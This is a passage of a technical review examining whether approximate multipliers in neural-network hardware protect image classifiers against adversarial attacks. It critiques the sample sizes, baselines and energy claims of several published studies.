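Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, tested fixed approximate multipliers against attacks of increasing confidence before proposing their own randomised defence. They built approximate versions of two large image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, using seven 8-bit multipliers from a public library. They then made adversarial images on the exact networks with the Carlini-Wagner attack and the closely related EAD attack, varying the confidence, which is the margin by which the wrong class had to lead.

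They plotted the results for two of the seven multipliers. Both restored the correct label fairly often when the attack had low or medium confidence. As the confidence rose, the share of restored labels fell below 20%.

Samavatian and colleagues also report how often one of these multipliers, KEM, changed an image's label, whether to the right label or to another wrong one. This share is an upper limit on the share of attacks that KEM corrected. The table gives the results for the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and for ordinary photographs.

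| Network | Images | Average L2 change | Label changed by the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Unaltered | 0 | 29% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial, lead of 10 | 1.69 | 68% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial, lead of 70 | 7.43 | 7% |
| ResNet50 | Unaltered | 0 | 19% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, lead of 30 | 1.63 | 11% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, lead of 140 | 9.22 | 0% |

The multiplier changed the labels of high-confidence adversarial images less often than those of ordinary photographs. On VGG16, it changed the labels of 29% of ordinary photographs but only 7% of attacks with a lead of 70. A more error-prone multiplier might undo more of these attacks, but it would probably also mislabel more ordinary photographs.

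The larger lead required a larger change to the image, and on VGG16 the average change grew more than fourfold. The change was still modest, since an L2 norm of 7.43 spread over a 224 × 224 colour image is a typical shift of about 2% of the pixel range. The fourfold increase does not measure the multiplier's protection, because Samavatian and colleagues set the lead in advance and a smaller one might have been enough. Finding the smallest change that fools an approximate network requires attacking that network directly.

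These experiments did not include the Ax-FPM, a floating-point multiplier whose errors may be larger than KEM's, so it might withstand somewhat larger leads. Still, the results show that an approximate multiplier can block many weak transfer attacks while blocking almost no strong ones, and the tests on LeNet-5 and AlexNet cannot rule out that the Ax-FPM behaves the same way.

### A second multiplier as a test of the explanation

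HEAP lowered the scores of important features, whereas the Ax-FPM raised them, so HEAP's results test whether stronger features protect the network. If stronger features were what stopped the attacks, HEAP should have given little or no protection.

HEAP gave nearly as much protection as the Ax-FPM. When Guesmi and colleagues repeated the LeNet-5 transfer test with HEAP, PGD succeeded on 30% of images, compared with 28% for the Ax-FPM, and DeepFool succeeded on 18%, compared with 17%. For six of the eight attacks, the success rates with the two multipliers were within five percentage points of each other.

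JSMA and the local search attack were the exceptions. JSMA succeeded on 42% of images with HEAP but only 9% with the Ax-FPM, and the local search attack succeeded on 41% with HEAP and 18% with the Ax-FPM. Both attacks make large changes to a few pixels. The Ax-FPM's errors tend to be greatest for large values, which may be why it disrupted these two attacks so much more than HEAP did.

Averaged over all eight attacks, the success rate was 22% with HEAP and 13% with the Ax-FPM. Most of the fall from 100% therefore occurred without any strengthening of features. The remaining nine points could equally come from stronger features or from larger errors, since the Ax-FPM's mean relative error is nearly three times HEAP's.

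HEAP is not a clean test because its errors differ from the Ax-FPM's in size as well as direction. A better comparison would use one multiplier that enlarges products and another that shrinks them by a similar amount. Such a pair looks feasible, because swapping the two inputs of each AMA5 cell in the small array multiplier reversed the direction of its error without changing its size much.

### Would an attacker know about the hardware?

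The transfer test assumes that the attacker does not know about the approximate multiplier. Guesmi and colleagues give the example of someone who correctly guesses that a digit reader uses LeNet-5, because that network is so common for the task, but does not know that the device multiplies inexactly. They present this as one possible scenario and offer no evidence of how common it is.

The scenario is reasonable for an attacker who prepares images in advance and never sees the results. Someone might make adversarial images for a popular public model and use them widely without checking which devices they fool. Approximate arithmetic would then stop a good share of these attacks, and the success rates in the transfer tests would be a fair guide to its value.

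The assumption is weaker if the attacker can see the device's answers. If Carlini-Wagner images fool the attacker's own copy every time but the device only 1% of the time, the attacker has strong evidence that the two compute differently, and the better the defence works against transfer attacks, the stronger this evidence is. If the device also reports probabilities, ordinary images would reveal the difference too, because the Ax-FPM makes the network much more confident.

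Researchers have used much smaller numerical differences to identify hardware. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes cases in which this rounding difference alone makes the same model give the same input a different label. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) introduced "boundary samples", images placed so close to a decision boundary that the predicted label reveals which machine processed them.

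In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) adapted PGD to search for an image that the same model labels differently on two platforms. A small classifier labels one of their images a frog when run in 16-bit floating point and a plane when run in 8-bit integers. When they knew which vision model was running, such images always distinguished one number format from another on the same processor. Using these images or the patterns in a model's output scores, they also told different graphics processors apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy, but neither method could distinguish two processors with nearly identical arithmetic. When they did not know the model, their accuracy was at most about three times that of random guessing.

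Zhang and colleagues' method requires access to each platform that the attacker wants to recognise. For the Ax-FPM, a software emulation might be enough. Guesmi and colleagues have published the adder and the layout of the multiplier, and announced in 2022 that they were releasing their source code. A manufacturer could keep a new design secret, but the attacker would still see that the device's answers differed from those of an exact network.

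An attacker may not need to identify the multiplier. They need only the exact copy of the network, which they already have in the transfer scenario, to widen the wrong class's lead, and they can keep widening it until the device gives the wrong label or the change to the image becomes too noticeable.

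## Repeat experiments with other multipliers and larger networks

Guesmi and colleagues tested two floating-point multipliers, but many approximate multipliers for neural networks work on 8-bit integers. Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, asked whether these also protect a network. They tested multipliers from EvoApprox8b, a public library of approximate circuits, one at a time, using eight in the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 and seven in those of AlexNet. They excluded any multiplier that reduced clean accuracy below 90% on MNIST or 75% on CIFAR-10.

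All the adversarial images in the repeat experiments were made on the exact network, so the approximate networks faced only transfer attacks. The exact network also ran on 8-bit numbers, so it differed from the approximate networks only in its multiplier.

Six of the ten attacks use gradients: FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), each in an L2 and an L∞ version. BIM is PGD without the random starting point. Three others add random noise, and the last reduces the image's contrast. None of the ten is a minimum-distance attack, so the tests leave out Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, the two that transferred worst to the Ax-FPM networks.

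The attack budgets ran from 0 to 2. In the L∞ norm, budgets above 0.5 are useless as a test, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. On LeNet-5, the L∞ versions of BIM and PGD already reduced all nine networks to 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.25.

The table gives LeNet-5's accuracy before and after four of the attacks. "Best" and "worst" are the multipliers with the highest and lowest accuracy under each attack.

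| Attack | Budget | Exact | Best approximate | Worst approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, L∞ | 0.2 | 98% → 54% | 98% → 56% | 90% → 23% |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.05 | 98% → 97% | 98% → 96% | 93% → 70% |
| PGD, L2 | 2 | 98% → 81% | 98% → 78% | 90% → 55% |
| Contrast reduction, L2 | 1.5 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 98% | 93% → 45% |

The worst multipliers made LeNet-5 much easier to fool, even with images designed for the exact network. Under BIM, the exact network lost 44 points and the worst approximate network lost 67. Under PGD at a budget of only 0.05, the exact network lost 1 point and the worst approximate network lost 23. The best multipliers kept LeNet-5 within three points of the exact network.

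Siddique and Hoque conclude that a smaller mean absolute error brings higher accuracy both with and without an attack. In their example, the multipliers L40 and JQQ have errors of 1.54% and 1.12%, and L40 was less accurate in both cases. But clean accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy under attack. With a third multiplier, FTA, LeNet-5 had a clean accuracy of 91%, compared with 96% for JQQ, but its accuracy under BIM at 0.2 was 49%, compared with 40% for JQQ.

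### The 53-point loss

The best-known figure from this work is the contrast result. In their DATE 2022 abstract, Siddique and Hoque report that an attack can reduce an approximate network's accuracy by 53% while reducing the exact network's by as little as 0.06%. In the text they attribute the loss to the L40 multiplier, but their heat map shows L40 falling only from 90% to 87%. The network that ended at 45% used another multiplier, JV3, and lost 48 points from a starting accuracy of 93%. The reported 53% is the gap between its final 45% and the exact network's 98%. Networks using the other seven multipliers lost at most three points.

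Contrast reduction is also hardly an adversarial attack. It is an ordinary photo edit that blends the image towards grey, and it needs no knowledge of the network's weights. On a 28 × 28 image, using an L2 budget of 1.5 changes each pixel by about 0.05, or 14 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel value.

JV3's accuracy didn't decline steadily as the contrast fell. It was 93% on the original images, 97% at a budget of 0.5, 77% at 1, 45% at 1.5 and 51% at 2. A likely cause is that most of an MNIST image is black background, which lowering the contrast turns into a single shade of dark grey. Most multiplications in the first layer then involve the same pixel value. If the circuit is very inaccurate for that value, the error repeats throughout each sum instead of cancelling out. That would be a serious fault in a digit reader, but it is little evidence of how well the network withstands an attacker.

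A preliminary test by Siddique and Hoque also shows that the effect of approximation depends heavily on the attack. They put another multiplier, L1G, into LeNet-5 and into a simpler network without convolutions. Both approximate networks did better than their exact versions under PGD but worse under contrast reduction.

### AlexNet

The choice of multiplier made little difference on AlexNet. Siddique and Hoque left out the results for gradient attacks because the approximate networks performed so much like the exact one. In the first experiments, by contrast, the Ax-FPM cut the success rate of transfer attacks on AlexNet from 100% to an average of 30%.

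The one clear difference favoured approximation. With uniform noise at an L∞ budget of 0.2, the exact AlexNet kept 47% accuracy, and the seven approximate versions kept between 47% and 58%. This type of attack redraws the noise until the exact network misclassifies the image, so the approximate networks had the advantage of facing noise selected against a different network. On LeNet-5, the approximate networks did worse despite this advantage, keeping between 13% and 38% accuracy at a budget of 1, while the exact network kept 48%.

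Siddique and Hoque also tested adversarial images made on one architecture against the other, and concluded that attacks transfer better when the attacker doesn't know which network the device runs. BIM images made on AlexNet with a budget of 0.05 cut the approximate LeNet-5's accuracy from 98% to 9%, while images made on LeNet-5 itself with the same budget cut it only to 97%. These results are hard to believe, because an attack made on a different network should not do more damage than one made on a network with the same weights. The two sets of images may have differed in scale or preparation. The approximate AlexNet in this test also had a clean accuracy of just 53% on CIFAR-10, although they had set a minimum of 75%.

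Their main finding doesn't depend on that test. Some approximate multipliers make a network easier to fool with images made on the same network with exact multipliers, so approximation is not a defence in general. They did not test the Ax-FPM, so whether it is a defence is a separate question.

### Deeper networks and very few images

Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues (2024) moved on to larger networks in *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers*. They tested LeNet-5 on MNIST, and ResNet-50 (52 convolutional layers) and VGG-19 (16) on CIFAR-10. They used six multipliers from two families, DRUM and scaleTRIM.

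DRUM keeps a few digits of each binary number, starting from the leading 1, and drops the rest. It sets the last kept digit to 1, so that its results are too high about as often as too low. DRUM-3, which keeps three digits, multiplies 75 by 100 as 80 × 112 and returns 8,960 instead of 7,500. It multiplies 95 by 95 as 80 × 80 and returns 6,400 instead of 9,025. ScaleTRIM also shortens the numbers, and some versions add a correction from a small table.

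Askarizadeh and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and PGD with budgets from 0 to 2. On ResNet-50, the largest gain in robust accuracy over the exact network was 10 points, with a scaleTRIM multiplier, and the largest loss was 30 points, with DRUM-3. On VGG-19 the results ranged from a gain of 12 points to a loss of 10. On LeNet-5 no gain exceeded 1.5625 points, and the largest loss was 10.9375.

Every difference reported for LeNet-5 is a multiple of 1/64 (1.5625% is 1/64 and 10.9375% is 7/64), so the sample was almost certainly 64 images, and the gain of 1.5625 points was one image. The differences for the two larger networks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of about 50 images. The 10-point gain on ResNet-50 would then amount to five images.

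Accuracy measured on n images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy. With 50 images and a true accuracy of 50%, that is 7 points, so the measured figure could easily be anywhere between 36% and 64%.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because images on which both succeed or both fail drop out. Suppose the approximate network gets five images right that the exact one gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. If neither network were really better, each of the five would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the two-sided probability of so lopsided a result would be

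2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

which just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the best case for a net gain of five. If six images went one way and one the other, the probability would be 0.125, and with eight against three it would be 0.23. The 12-point gain on VGG-19, a net six images, could reach 0.03 at best.

Even these figures are too generous, because the reported gains are the largest of many. Six multipliers, three attacks and two norms make 36 comparisons at each budget, or 360 over ten budgets. If only one of the two networks, exact or approximate, classified each of five images correctly in every comparison, all five would favour the approximate network by chance about once in 32 comparisons. That would produce about eleven apparent gains of 10 points.

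The loss of 30 points with DRUM-3, or 15 images, is better supported. If no images changed in the opposite direction, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be 0.00006. DRUM-3 was also the worst multiplier on ResNet-50 generally, and had already reduced that network's clean accuracy by 7 points.

A larger sample would have settled much of this. If the two networks differ on 20% of images, with 15% favouring the approximate network and 5% the exact one, about 160 images would give an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point gain. Detecting a 2-point gain when the networks differ on 10% of images would take about 2,000. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, but emulation is slow. Askarizadeh and colleagues needed 88 seconds for a single evaluation of ResNet-50 and four days for the full set.

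Their settings also probably made one of the two iterative attacks weaker than it should have been. They list 50 steps for both, with a step size of 0.2 for BIM and 0.01 for PGD, but don't say whether the step size is a distance or a fraction of the budget. If it is a distance, one BIM step overshoots the whole budget at the small budgets where most of the gains appeared, so the attack can't refine its direction. If it is a fraction, 50 PGD steps add up to only half the budget.

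### Searching for a good combination

The approximate networks so far each used one multiplier throughout. *Robust DCNN* (2026), from the same group, allows a different multiplier in each layer of ResNet-50. It optimises the combination for both clean accuracy and robustness with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly selects the best candidates, then mixes and mutates them. The paper reports improvements of 31% in accuracy and 30% in robustness over the exact model at a budget of 0.15.

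The gain in accuracy cannot be in clean accuracy over the 2024 ResNet-50, which already classified 93.54% of images correctly and so could improve by less than seven points. A gain of 31 points would require the exact network to have a clean accuracy of at most 69%, and a relative gain of 31% would require at most 76%. Perhaps the baseline lost accuracy when the researchers converted it to 8 bits, or "accuracy" here includes images under attack. The headline figures don't come with details of the attack, the sample size or the baseline accuracy, so they don't show that approximation improved a network that was working properly.

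Searching also makes small samples more misleading. With the seven multipliers of the 2024 study, including the exact one, a network with 52 convolutional layers has 7⁵², or roughly 10⁴⁴, combinations. Some of them will do well on any given 50 images by chance, and a genetic algorithm is good at finding those. The winning combination therefore needs to be tested on images not used in the search.

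A similar search with a much larger sample found a smaller effect. Elias (2025), in *Leveraging Quantization and Approximate Computing to Enhance Adversarial Defense*, used ResNet-32 and a multiplier with 256 levels of approximation. The multiplier sets chosen columns of the long multiplication to zero, and higher levels remove more significant columns. He ran NSGA-II twice, each time for 30 generations of 50 configurations, and measured accuracy on 10,000 images.

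His network had already gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 53.7% with exact multiplication. One configuration that the search found raised this to 58.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Another raised it to 60.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

A gain of 4.3 points is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even for the best of 3,000 configurations. If the exact and approximate networks differed on 10% of the 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the gain.

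But Elias's search optimised the network against one transfer attack, which used PGD images made on a separately trained floating-point ResNet-32 without adversarial training. When the adversarially trained network started from that ResNet-32's weights, the same images cut its accuracy to about 7%, even with exact multiplication. He did not run the search for that case, so the extra four points may not help against an attacker who has the right weights.

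### What counts as the exact network

Della Torca ran another set of experiments with Barbareschi and colleagues and reached a more favourable conclusion. *Secure and Efficient Deep Learning* (Della Torca, 2025) describes tests on three CIFAR-10 classifiers: MinNet (a small network), ResNet8 and ResNet24. Each came in floating-point, exact 8-bit and approximate 8-bit versions. For the approximate version, NSGA-II chose a multiplier from a library for each layer. Here the algorithm optimised for low power, small chip area and little loss of accuracy, and robustness to attacks was not one of its objectives.

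He used BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to make adversarial images on the floating-point network, then tested the successful ones on the other two versions. He also ran the one-pixel attack directly on each version. This is a query attack that uses a genetic algorithm to find a few pixels to change. Each pair of figures in the table gives an attack's success rate against the exact 8-bit network, then against the approximate one.

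| Attack | MinNet | ResNet8 | ResNet24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, transferred | 36%, 31% | 16%, 16% | 12%, 13% |
| PGD, transferred | 36%, 34% | 16%, 14% | 14%, 12% |
| Carlini-Wagner, transferred | 72%, 69% | 51%, 43% | 52%, 49% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 89%, 87% | 89%, 89% | 89%, 87% |
| One-pixel, direct | 77%, 76% | 51%, 27% | 44%, 30% |

Comparing the approximate network only with the floating-point one overstates the benefit of inexact multiplication. On ResNet8, BIM fooled the floating-point version on 99.8% of images, and only 16% of those images fooled the approximate version. They fooled the exact 8-bit version just as often, so the inexact multiplication contributed nothing in this case. Over the four transfer attacks and three networks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

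Most of that protection probably came from retraining. Della Torca applied quantization during training, so the 8-bit networks had different weights from the floating-point originals. Elias separated the effect of retraining from that of 8-bit arithmetic for FGSM on ResNet-8. Running the same weights in 8 bits instead of floating point changed robust accuracy from 2.5% to 2.3%, while switching to separately trained weights raised it to about 18%. Guesmi and colleagues kept the weights fixed, so retraining cannot explain their results.

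The one-pixel attack gives the best evidence for a real benefit. It needs no gradient, and Della Torca ran it on the approximate network itself, so a displaced boundary can't explain its failures. On ResNet8, the attack succeeded on 51% of images with exact 8-bit multiplication and 27% with approximate multiplication. The reduction was smaller on ResNet24 and almost absent on MinNet.

Still, the attack makes large changes to a very few pixels. The Ax-FPM, too, was far better than HEAP at stopping such attacks, and the advantage may not carry over to small changes spread across the image. Approximation can also distort the class probabilities that guide the genetic algorithm. HopSkipJump uses only labels, so it would be a better check.

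Della Torca says that his results answer the question of whether approximation is a defence "in a complete and definitive manner" and refute Siddique and Hoque. The group had earlier reached the opposite conclusion from this line of work, warning that approximation may compromise robustness. He also argues that gradient attacks are no threat to these networks because their loss has no usable derivative. But adversarial images made with DeepFool on the floating-point version still fooled the approximate networks almost nine times in ten.

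The DeepFool rates for MinNet and ResNet24 are identical to two decimal places (89.34% and 86.75% for both networks), so one pair may be a copying error. The ResNet8 rates are different and just as high.

### Why the results differ

The circuits err in different ways. The Ax-FPM's error shrinks along with the numbers it multiplies, so it would typically return about 1,200 for 30 times 30, which is 900. In EvoApprox8b, a multiplier's mean absolute error is a percentage of the full range of products, which is about 65,000 for two 8-bit numbers. L40's 1.54% is therefore an average error of about 1,000, which is larger than the product of 30 and 30.

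Della Torca lists one multiplier from the same library with a mean absolute error of 0.52% but a mean relative error of 27%, and another with 3.08% and 136%. Neural networks produce many small products, and errors that don't shrink with the products distort the pattern of a layer's output, which Alahakoon and colleagues consider essential to preserve. This would explain why L40 and JV3 harmed LeNet-5, while the Ax-FPM's large but proportional error did not.

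The same multiplier can affect two networks very differently. With KEM, Siddique and Hoque's AlexNet kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as with exact multiplication. Samavatian and colleagues found that KEM changed VGG16's answer on 29% of unaltered photographs. A result for one multiplier in one network is therefore little evidence about another pairing, and a search through many pairings will find both gains and losses.

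The attacks differ in how far they push an image past the exact network's boundary. Siddique and Hoque used gradient attacks that apply a set perturbation budget whether or not the label has changed, and they found little or no protection. Della Torca's BIM and PGD attacks take steps of 1/255 and seem to stop at the first wrong label, and few of their images transferred. Samavatian and colleagues saw the same contrast when they varied how far the attack went past the boundary. It also appeared with two software defences that do not use an inexact multiplier.

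DeepFool fits this pattern less well. It looks for a small change, yet 89% of its images fooled the approximate ResNet8, compared with 35% for Guesmi and colleagues' AlexNet. Della Torca's version may have made larger changes than necessary. On MinNet, his plots show DeepFool changes of up to 0.2, while those of BIM stay below about 0.035. His Carlini-Wagner transfer rates are high because they count only the images that had already fooled the floating-point ResNet8. These were just 17% of the images, presumably the easiest to attack.

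The choice of budget can hide or create a difference between multipliers. Every network keeps its clean accuracy at a tiny budget and falls to zero at a large one, so multipliers can differ only at budgets in between. Even there, JV3's results are erratic. Under the L∞ version of PGD, it kept 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.05 and 74% at 0.10. A tester who tried only one of these budgets could have reported that JV3 was 27 points below the exact network, or 19 points below it.

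None of these later studies used the Ax-FPM or any other floating-point multiplier. They show that the Ax-FPM's apparent protection does not extend to approximate multipliers in general, but they do not show whether an attack on the exact network, with a fixed, stated budget and a few thousand images, would also fool a network that uses the Ax-FPM.

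## Accuracy loss, energy savings and the comparison with quantization

Guesmi and colleagues say that defensive approximation uses less energy and that a trained network keeps its accuracy on the new multiplier without retraining. Their first tests, in 2021, support the accuracy claim for small networks. The Ax-FPM lowered LeNet-5's accuracy on MNIST from 97.93% to 97.67%. The paper's text gives this drop as 0.01%, but it is 0.26 percentage points, or 26 images in a test set of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. Some of the 8-bit multipliers in the repeat experiments reduced accuracy much more, taking LeNet-5 from 98% to 90%.

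Those first networks used the Ax-FPM only in their convolutional layers. In 2022, Guesmi and colleagues also approximated the fully connected layers, the final layers in which every output depends on every input. They added a deeper network, VGG-11, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With every layer approximated, AlexNet lost 14% of its accuracy and VGG-11 lost 26%.

They then made individual layers exact again to see which mattered most. The table gives the share of images that each version classified correctly, counting only those that the fully exact network got right.

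| Layers computed exactly | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 73.2% |
| First convolutional layer | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Second convolutional layer | 93.4% | 83.6% |
| Third convolutional layer | 93.4% | 83.6% |
| Any one fully connected layer | 88.0% | 75.4% |
| All fully connected layers | 95.0% | 78.9% |

Keeping the first layer exact recovers most of the lost accuracy in both networks. VGG-11's accuracy would fall from 76.3% to about 56% if every layer were approximate, but only to about 74% if the first layer were exact. Guesmi and colleagues report 73% for their approximate VGG-11, so their network almost certainly had some exact layers.

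The counting method can only detect losses, because it leaves out images that the exact network got wrong and the approximate one might get right. This may be why AlexNet with exact fully connected layers loses 5% here but lost only one point in the 2021 tests, which used the same design.

The samples were also small. The approximate VGG-11 took two hours per image, so the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken 11 years. Three of the VGG-11 figures match 52, 69 and 56 correct answers out of 71. With a sample of that size, making the first layer exact would have produced 17 more correct answers, too many to be chance. The finer ranking of the layers is less reliable, because the second and third convolutional layers have identical figures in both networks, as do the three fully connected layers. That would be a remarkable coincidence if each layer had been measured separately.

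### Why the first layer matters

Every later layer works from the first layer's output, so an error there affects them all. The first layer's errors also have the least chance to average out, because each of its sums in VGG-11 has 27 products (a 3 × 3 filter over three colours), compared with 4,608 in the deepest convolutional layers.

Siddique, Khalil and Hoque (2025), in *Explainable AI-Guided Efficient Approximate DNN Generation for Multi-Pod Systolic Arrays*, reached a similar ranking using conductance, which estimates how much of a class's score passes through a given neuron. Conductance is computed by fading the image in from black and, at each step, multiplying the change in the neuron's output by how strongly the class score responds to that output. Adding up the results over a whole layer gives that layer's importance. The first convolutional layer ranked highest in ResNet-18, ResNet-34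 and ResNet-50, and the second ranked highest in LeNet-5. This importance is not the same as sensitivity to multiplier errors, but the two rankings agree for the deeper networks.

Keeping the first layer exact uses little extra energy, since that layer does only about 1% of the multiplications in a standard VGG-11. But the chip then needs both exact and approximate multipliers, and someone has to find out which layers need the exact ones. The simplest version of the proposal, replacing every multiplier in a trained network, worked for LeNet-5's convolutional layers but would have greatly reduced VGG-11's accuracy.

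### The size of the error is a poor guide

Emulating an approximate multiplier is slow, so designers sometimes add random noise to the network instead, similar in size to the multiplier's error. Siddique and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5 with a multiplier whose mean absolute error was 5.09%. They used a published formula to calculate the equivalent noise as 0.0736. Noise of that size reduced accuracy by 10%, while the multiplier reduced it by 60%.

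One reason is that the formula assumed evenly spread inputs, and a real network's inputs are not evenly spread. Another is that new random noise is drawn for each product, whereas a multiplier makes the same error every time it multiplies the same two numbers. Alahakoon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own error formula, because neighbouring inputs to a convolution are similar and their errors can therefore be correlated and fail to cancel.

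The Ax-FPM, an even clearer example, has a mean absolute error of 8% of the largest possible product. This is higher than the error of the multiplier that ruined LeNet-5's accuracy, yet the same type of network lost only 0.26 points of accuracy with the Ax-FPM, probably because the Ax-FPM's errors are mostly proportional. A designer therefore can't predict the likely accuracy loss from a multiplier's data sheet.

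### Energy and delay

Guesmi and colleagues simulated their multipliers, including the approximate bfloat16 multiplier, as circuits in 45-nanometre technology. The table gives each multiplier's energy and delay as fractions of those of an exact 32-bit multiplier, along with its reported accuracy.

| Multiplier | Energy | Delay | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 32-bit | 1 | 1 | 98.89% | 81% | 76.3% |
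| Ax-FPM (approximate 32-bit) | 0.487 | 0.29 | 98.76% | 79.34% | 73% |
| Exact bfloat16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 98.89% | 81% | 76.3% |
| Approximate bfloat16 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 98.76% | 79.34% | 73% |

The Ax-FPM uses about half the energy of an exact 32-bit multiplier. An ordinary bfloat16 multiplier uses 18% less energy than the Ax-FPM and loses no accuracy. If the only goal is to save energy, bfloat16 is therefore the better choice, and many chips already support it. The Ax-FPM's remaining advantages are a delay 28% shorter than bfloat16's and whatever robustness it provides.

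The approximate bfloat16 multiplier is a stronger candidate than the Ax-FPM because it uses less energy and has a shorter delay. The proper baseline for it is exact bfloat16. Relative to that baseline, it halves the multiplier's energy and cuts its delay by 70%, but lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on ImageNet.

In the 2021 simulations by Guesmi and colleagues, the Ax-FPM's mantissa unit used 39.5% of the energy of an exact one. The multiplier's other parts stay exact, so the proportion of energy saved across the whole multiplier is smaller.

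The saving for a whole chip is even smaller. In their conclusions, Guesmi and colleagues describe the reductions as those of the approximate network, although they simulated only multipliers. If multipliers use 20% of a device's energy and memory uses 50%, the Ax-FPM would save about 10% of the total. Exact bfloat16 would save 12% of the total in the multipliers and perhaps another 25% in memory, because its numbers take up half as many bits. Similarly, a faster multiplier speeds up the device only if the multiplier was limiting its speed.

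Siddique and colleagues include memory access in their energy model, at 2.7 picojoules per byte, and report a sevenfold reduction in energy for LeNet-5 and roughly a twofold one for ResNet-50. However, their method also skips up to 75% of the neurons in some layers, so approximate multiplication accounts for only part of the saving. They put the accuracy loss at 1–2%, but in their list of best configurations, accuracy falls from 98% to 94% or 95% for LeNet-5 and from 92% to between 81% and 89% for ResNet-34.

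Integer quantization also competes with approximate computing on energy savings. Elias cites one study in which 8-bit numbers saved up to 85% of the energy with little or no loss of accuracy, and another in which approximate multipliers saved 32% with an accuracy loss of up to 2.4%. The studies used different hardware and baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no obvious advantage for approximation.

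### Do attacks transfer to quantized networks?

Researchers have also proposed quantization as a defence, either alone or, as in EMPIR, in an ensemble of networks with different precisions. Guesmi and colleagues compared the Ax-FPM on CIFAR-10 with two 4-bit networks, one with only quantized weights and the other with quantized weights and activations. The table gives the success rates of attacks made on an exact 32-bit network and includes the bfloat16 results from their follow-up.

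| Attack | Ax-FPM | 4-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights only | Exact bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38% | 60% | 61% | 100% |
| PGD | 31% | 74% | 73% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17% | 68% | 68% | 100% |

The 4-bit networks had the same clean accuracy as the Ax-FPM network, 80%, so the Ax-FPM blocked more attacks for the same loss of accuracy. But the networks differed in more than their arithmetic. Guesmi and colleagues trained the 4-bit networks separately, with six convolutional layers and batch normalisation, while their AlexNet had five convolutional layers. They don't say exactly which network produced the images for the 4-bit tests. They also used an ordinary method of 4-bit training, whereas defensive quantization, the published defence they name, adds a constraint that stops layers from amplifying small changes.

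The bfloat16 test isolates the effect of precision better, since it changes little else. Rounding to bfloat16 alters each number by at most 0.4%, which was too little to stop these attacks or reduce accuracy.

### Does approximation add anything to quantization?

Siddique and Hoque concluded that approximation reduces the robustness gained from quantization. Under an L∞ PGD attack with a budget of 0.2, 8-bit quantization raised the accuracy of the exact LeNet-5 by 58 percentage points, to 59%. Replacing the exact 8-bit multiplier with the approximate multiplier L40 then lowered accuracy by 35 points, to 24%.

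L40 was the worst of the eight approximate multipliers in this test, and 12N4 and 1AGV kept the full 59%. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that some approximate multipliers undo the apparent benefit of quantization.

That benefit is doubtful because the 58 points only measure how poorly adversarial images made on the unquantized network transferred to its 8-bit version. The gain is also surprisingly large for a network with the same weights, given that bfloat16 rounding stopped none of Guesmi and colleagues' attacks.

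Elias found the opposite effect in his master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin. His adversarially trained ResNet-32 was more accurate under attack with both quantization and approximation than with quantization alone. In the abstract, he reports a gain of 2 to 6 points, with no loss of clean accuracy at the lower end and a loss of 2 points at the upper end. In the conclusion, he reports a gain of only 1 to 2 points, although the two configurations he describes in detail gained 4.3 and 6.9.

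He blames the disagreement on Siddique and Hoque's small selection of multipliers and their lack of retraining. He retrained his own networks for 8-bit arithmetic, but not for approximate multiplication. He trained them with 8-bit numbers from the start, fine-tuned them for two epochs (passes through the training images) in the emulator, and gave them two more epochs of adversarial training, all with exact multipliers. He then searched for approximate settings without changing the weights. His gain is therefore evidence for approximation without retraining, though only in a network that has already had adversarial training.

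The two studies are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Siddique and Hoque reported results for all eight of their multipliers, good and bad, while Elias searched thousands of combinations for the best one.

Elias's PGD tests, like his FGSM tests, suggest that the gains he also credits to quantization, around 30 to 50 points depending on the attack, came from the separately trained weights. Each set of weights was a little harder to fool with images made for the other. PGD images made on the floating-point ResNet-32 fooled that network's weights every time, in whichever number format he ran them, while the 8-bit weights kept about 7% accuracy. When he made the images on the 8-bit network, the 8-bit weights fell to 0% and the floating-point weights kept about 7%.

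### Recent tests of quantized networks

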